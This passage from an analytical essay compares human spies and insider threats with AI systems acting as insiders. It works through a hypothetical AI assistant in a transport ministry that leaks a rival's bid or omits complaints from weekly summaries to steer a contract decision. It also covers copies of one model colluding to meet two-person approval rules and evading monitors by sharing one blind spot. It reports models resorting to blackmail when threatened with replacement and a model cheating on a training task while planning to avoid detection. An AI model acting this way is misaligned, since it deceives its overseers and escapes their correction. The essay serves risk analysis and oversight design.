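Ames and Snowden both had outside help. The KGB paid Ames and gave him a go-between, and journalists spent years working out what Snowden's files meant. Martin and Mercer think insiders can do the most harm when a capable outside group recruits and directs them.

In the CERT cases, which cover fraud, sabotage, misuse and the theft of intellectual property, about six in ten insiders had no known accomplice. Outsiders had recruited or induced 14 per cent of the insiders, according to the Software Engineering Institute. Spies depend more on outsiders because they need somebody to receive the secrets. Herbig found that 40 per cent of the Americans who began espionage-related offences after 1990 had been recruited, three-fifths of them by a foreign intelligence service and the rest by family or friends.

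An AI with aims of its own has no intelligence service behind it. It wouldn't need one to delete a database, but to trade secrets for something it wanted, it would have to find a recipient and persuade them to deal with it. Ames could do this by walking into an embassy he knew a lot about. The AI would need less help than Snowden with understanding the files, because it could sort them itself. Not having a partner should therefore slow down espionage a good deal and sabotage hardly at all.

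The position is different if an outsider gets control of the AI, because the outsider then supplies both the motive and the knowledge of what is valuable. Martin and Mercer mention that an attacker can do this by planting instructions in what the system reads. *AI Security Priorities* adds that someone who compromises one agent in a team may be able to spread their influence to the others, which a handler could not do by recruiting one clerk.

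Working alone also removes some of the ways human spies get caught. Bank deposits gave Ames away, and a defector exposed Howard. Routine monitoring also missed Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI for more than two decades. Graves recounts that the FBI identified him only after getting evidence from a Russian source. An AI acting for itself has no bank account to examine and no handler who might change sides.

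### Many copies of one model

Harmful insiders are rare. Taylor and Snow, who studied the motives of American spies, estimated that fewer than one in 100,000 people with access to classified information ever commit treason, presumably counting only those who were caught. Organisations can tolerate that rate partly because one person's betrayal is largely independent of another's.

Suppose a department has 2,000 employees, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a harmful insider. It should expect two harmful insiders, and the chance of having none is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 per cent. Now suppose it instead uses 2,000 copies of one model, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a harmful aim. The expected number is still two, but there is a 99.9 per cent chance that no copies are harmful and a 0.1 per cent chance that all 2,000 are. Real copies would fall somewhere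 between these two cases, because they get different tasks and, as Anthropic's replays showed, don't behave identically even in the same situation.

The human cases include nothing like collusion between copies of one AI model. Only 11.5 per cent of the insiders in the CERT collection worked with another insider, and many ordinary safeguards depend on such collusion being rare. Someone who replied to Shlegeris observed that your accountant and your electrician would struggle to agree on a scheme to cheat you, but would find it much easier if they shared a brain. Where an act needs two approvals, copies of one model could obtain both faster than a human insider who first has to find an accomplice.

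Copies of an AI can also repeat a failed attempt. If a company catches an engineer breaking its rules, it can dismiss them or have them arrested, and Shlegeris notes that this limits how often insiders can experiment. An AI whose attempt fails without being detected loses nothing, and another copy may make the same attempt the next day. But unless the copies share information, the next one will probably make the same mistake.

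Many copies of an AI system should be easier to detect than one, provided that their chances of exposure are largely independent. If each of 100 copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing itself, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent. Catching one is then evidence against all of them, whereas the arrest of Aldrich Ames in 1994 did not expose Robert Hanssen, who had also spied for Moscow. But if every copy relies on the same guess about what the staff overlook, and the guess is right, the chance that any copy is exposed stays close to 1 per cent.

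Acting on the discovery may be harder. A company with 100 human developers can dismiss the one who keeps pushing broken code and lose 1 per cent of its workforce. If 100 agents run on one model, a fix for one affects all of them. That gives managers a reason to treat the first bad sign as a small technical fault, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in June.

### Punishment

Fear of getting caught restrains people. Ames said he might not have started if he had known about the polygraph, and Montes never took a document out of the building. Security departments try to encourage this fear. Martin and Mercer adapt deterrence to AI, but they direct it at outsiders who might tamper with a system, not at the system itself.

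A model can't be imprisoned. The nearest equivalents are shutting it down and retraining it, and it isn't clear that these threats would deter it. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, the prospect of replacement was one of the things that led models to do harm. A model might also be indifferent to what happens after its current task, and would then have little reason to wait until it understood the office. It would probably act earlier than a human who feared punishment, and fail more often. It wouldn't act effectively any sooner, because L doesn't depend on how careful the insider is.

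The expectation of visible early failure seems strongest here. It is weaker for an AI whose long-term aim requires it to keep its position, because such an AI would have a practical reason for caution whether or not it feared anything.

### Physical presence

Human insiders can carry material out by hand, as Winner did with a folded report, Manning with discs, and Ames with several pounds of paper. An AI has no body, so it needs an electronic route or a person to help it, and on a network with no outside connection it may have neither. In an ordinary office with internet access, this makes little difference to a leak. Lacking a body does limit physical sabotage, though Martin and Mercer note that AI systems can already act through infrastructure controls and that robots are reducing this limitation.

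Sending information out electronically usually leaves a log, unlike carrying it out in a briefcase. But colleagues have no chance to notice an electronic transfer in person, whereas Teixeira's saw him writing on a sticky note. That loss may be small, since MITRE's *Economic Espionage*, a study of why employees do or don't report suspicious incidents, put the reporting rate at no more than 39 per cent.

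### Records, repeat tests and internal activity

An organisation can keep a complete record of what an AI reads, writes and does. It can also pause the system, copy it and question the copies, as Graves points out. It can rerun a decision with one fact changed to see whether the AI still acts the same way, which nobody could do with Ames's decision to write the letter in April 1985.

Researchers can read part of a model's internal activity using Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate the numerical patterns inside a model into ordinary sentences. According to Graves, these translations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview more often suspected they were being tested than their written answers showed. In one case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while its internal activity included thoughts about how to avoid detection. The translations are partial,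 and nobody can check them against a perfect original, but they are still more than any employer has had for a human. Polygraphs, for example, measure sweat and pulse, and Ames passed two of them.

All this makes detection easier only if somebody looks. Anthropic had full transcripts of its models' intrusions for months before it noticed the intrusions. Martin and Mercer, in their commentary for RUSI, predict that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones, because they can take in more information and are better at spotting patterns in it. The 2026 cases don't refute this, because the agents made little effort to hide from people. But they show how much an investigator can recover afterwards, which the prediction doesn't cover.

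Frequent testing could also slow down a careful AI. A new employee may misjudge many things about an office but never has to wonder whether the office itself is fake. An AI that knows its developer runs simulations has to consider whether a tempting opportunity is real, and waiting for better evidence takes time.

| Feature | Effective action, compared with human insiders | Detection, compared with human insiders |
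|---|---|---|
| Authorised access | faster if access is broad; no useful comparison if it is limited to single tasks | harder, because reading widely is part of the job |
| Motive onset | faster, with no years of loyal service first | harder on the job; possibly easier before deployment |
| Outside help | slower for espionage, about the same for sabotage, faster if an outsider directs the AI | harder without payments or handlers to trace |
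| Many copies | faster where an act needs several people | easier if the copies fail independently and somebody follows up |
| Punishment | earlier attempts, but not earlier success | easier, except where the AI needs to keep its post |
| Physical presence | slower on isolated networks, about the same elsewhere | somewhat easier, because electronic routes leave logs |
| Records, repeat tests and internal activity | slower for an AI that suspects a test | much easier once somebody looks |

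These entries can't be added up into a single verdict, because most acts depend on only a few of them.

### Six months in a ministry

A transport ministry with 800 staff must decide by the end of June whether to renew a railway company's contract. In January it hires an analyst, Daniel, and starts using an AI assistant that can read all the staff's mail, draft replies and write a weekly summary for the minister. Suppose both start out wanting the company to keep its contract, whatever the evidence about its trains.

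If each member of staff sends 30 emails a day, the ministry produces 3 million in 125 working days. Daniel receives 60 a day, or 7,500 over the same period. Within its first week the assistant could have information that Daniel might have by March: who is drafting the recommendation, which officials oppose renewal, and when the finance ministry has to agree.

The human insider also learns things over lunch with colleagues. By June he has gathered that the minister settles most questions by telephone with one old adviser, and that two senior officials stopped reading the AI assistant's summaries after it got a figure wrong in April. Nobody has put either fact in an email, so the assistant has no access to them.

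Both could help the company by telling it what a rival has offered to charge. Daniel could plausibly do this in about 12 weeks, the time Winner took. The assistant could find the price on its first day, but it would have to send the company a message, which the company might report to the ministry. The message would also leave a record, whereas Daniel could mention the price over coffee without leaving one.

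The assistant could slant what the minister believes sooner than a human insider could. When Daniel is a new analyst, three other people rewrite his paragraphs, and Montes needed more than seven years to reach a position of influence. The assistant is given the weekly summary from the start because a manager decided it should be. This arrangement is plausible. Graves quotes the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, who said in April 2026 that AI co-workers would help the agency's analysts to "draft key judgments" within a couple of years.

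If the assistant chooses ten items for each summary from 300 candidates, it could leave out a complaint about late trains most weeks without any single omission looking strange. It is much less certain that this would save the contract. Passenger groups also write to newspapers, and the officials who oppose renewal will say so in meetings. If the old adviser travels by train, the summaries may have no effect. The assistant has a position of influence but does not know how the ministry really makes decisions.

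If an official became suspicious in July, a reviewer could check all 7,800 items behind the 26 summaries in 65 hours, at half a minute each. The ministry could also give fresh copies of the assistant the same mail with a different company's name in it and see whether the complaints reappear. That test wouldn't work on Daniel, who would remember the first version. But a slant in the results wouldn't show its cause, since a quirk of training could produce the same omissions as a deliberate plan. Graves says of intelligence agencies that a company can patch its model but can't recall an estimate that officials have already used. The ministry, too, would still have to work out which decisions had relied on the summaries.

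None of this checking happens without the suspicious official. If the finance ministry uses the same model to examine the transport ministry's case, its second opinion may have the same slant, whereas Daniel would have needed an ally in the finance ministry to influence both.

### Acts with and without a human precedent

The human cases apply best to a single insider who uses ordinary access to leak, copy or destroy something. Several people did this within five months of starting in the relevant post, and an AI with the same access would probably get through any preparatory reading faster. The human cases apply less well to frauds that run for years, because these require a sense of what auditors overlook, which an agent that keeps poor notes between sessions might never develop.

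The time human insiders took to gain influence could overstate or understate how long an AI would need. Those people spent years earning trust that an organisation may give an AI from the start. But their colleagues also took them seriously as colleagues, and nobody knows how readily officials will follow an AI's judgement after it has made a few mistakes. Steering a ministry is also very open-ended work, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with a checkable answer and on open-ended ones. In one of their evaluations, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote.

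No human case resembles hundreds of insiders with the same disposition acting at once. Military coups are perhaps the closest comparison, and the evidence from them is that success depends heavily on whether other people expect the plotters to win. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is most useful for this kind of takeover, because an AI could not run an institution unless a great many people changed what they do. It could leak the railway bid without any such change.

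### Insiders without motives, and insiders who have read the case files

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) reject the basic premise of the comparison. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever text they are given and can't step back when the plot becomes absurd. A truly general intelligence, they argue, would stop and question an instruction that was leading to ruin. On this view, the Hugging Face break-in exposed the limits of AI's generality, and a model that never questions its instructions can't betray anyone because it has no aims of its own.

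This argument is partly persuasive. An agent that is just pressing on with a task doesn't save up knowledge for later or apply for a better post. Its nearest human counterpart is a careless employee, so we can learn little about it from when spies choose to act. But the agents' lack of a grudge didn't make Hugging Face's servers any safer. The ability to reflect doesn't guarantee a good result either. Ames had time to think about his plan and still went to the embassy. A more reflective AI might question its instructions and arrive at aims that its employer likes even less.

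Some critics instead find the human evidence too comforting, because every insider in it was slow, forgetful and alone compared with an AI. Martin and Mercer point out that a model's training data may include every known insider case. A model could therefore start with what Ames had learned by the time he was caught.

An AI system could certainly avoid some of the mistakes that past human insiders made. But most known cases involve people who were caught, so they are a better guide to what fails than to what works, and they describe other offices in other decades. An AI in a transport ministry, for example, would still have to find out whether anybody there reads the mail server's logs, and the one technician who knows may never have had a reason to write it down.
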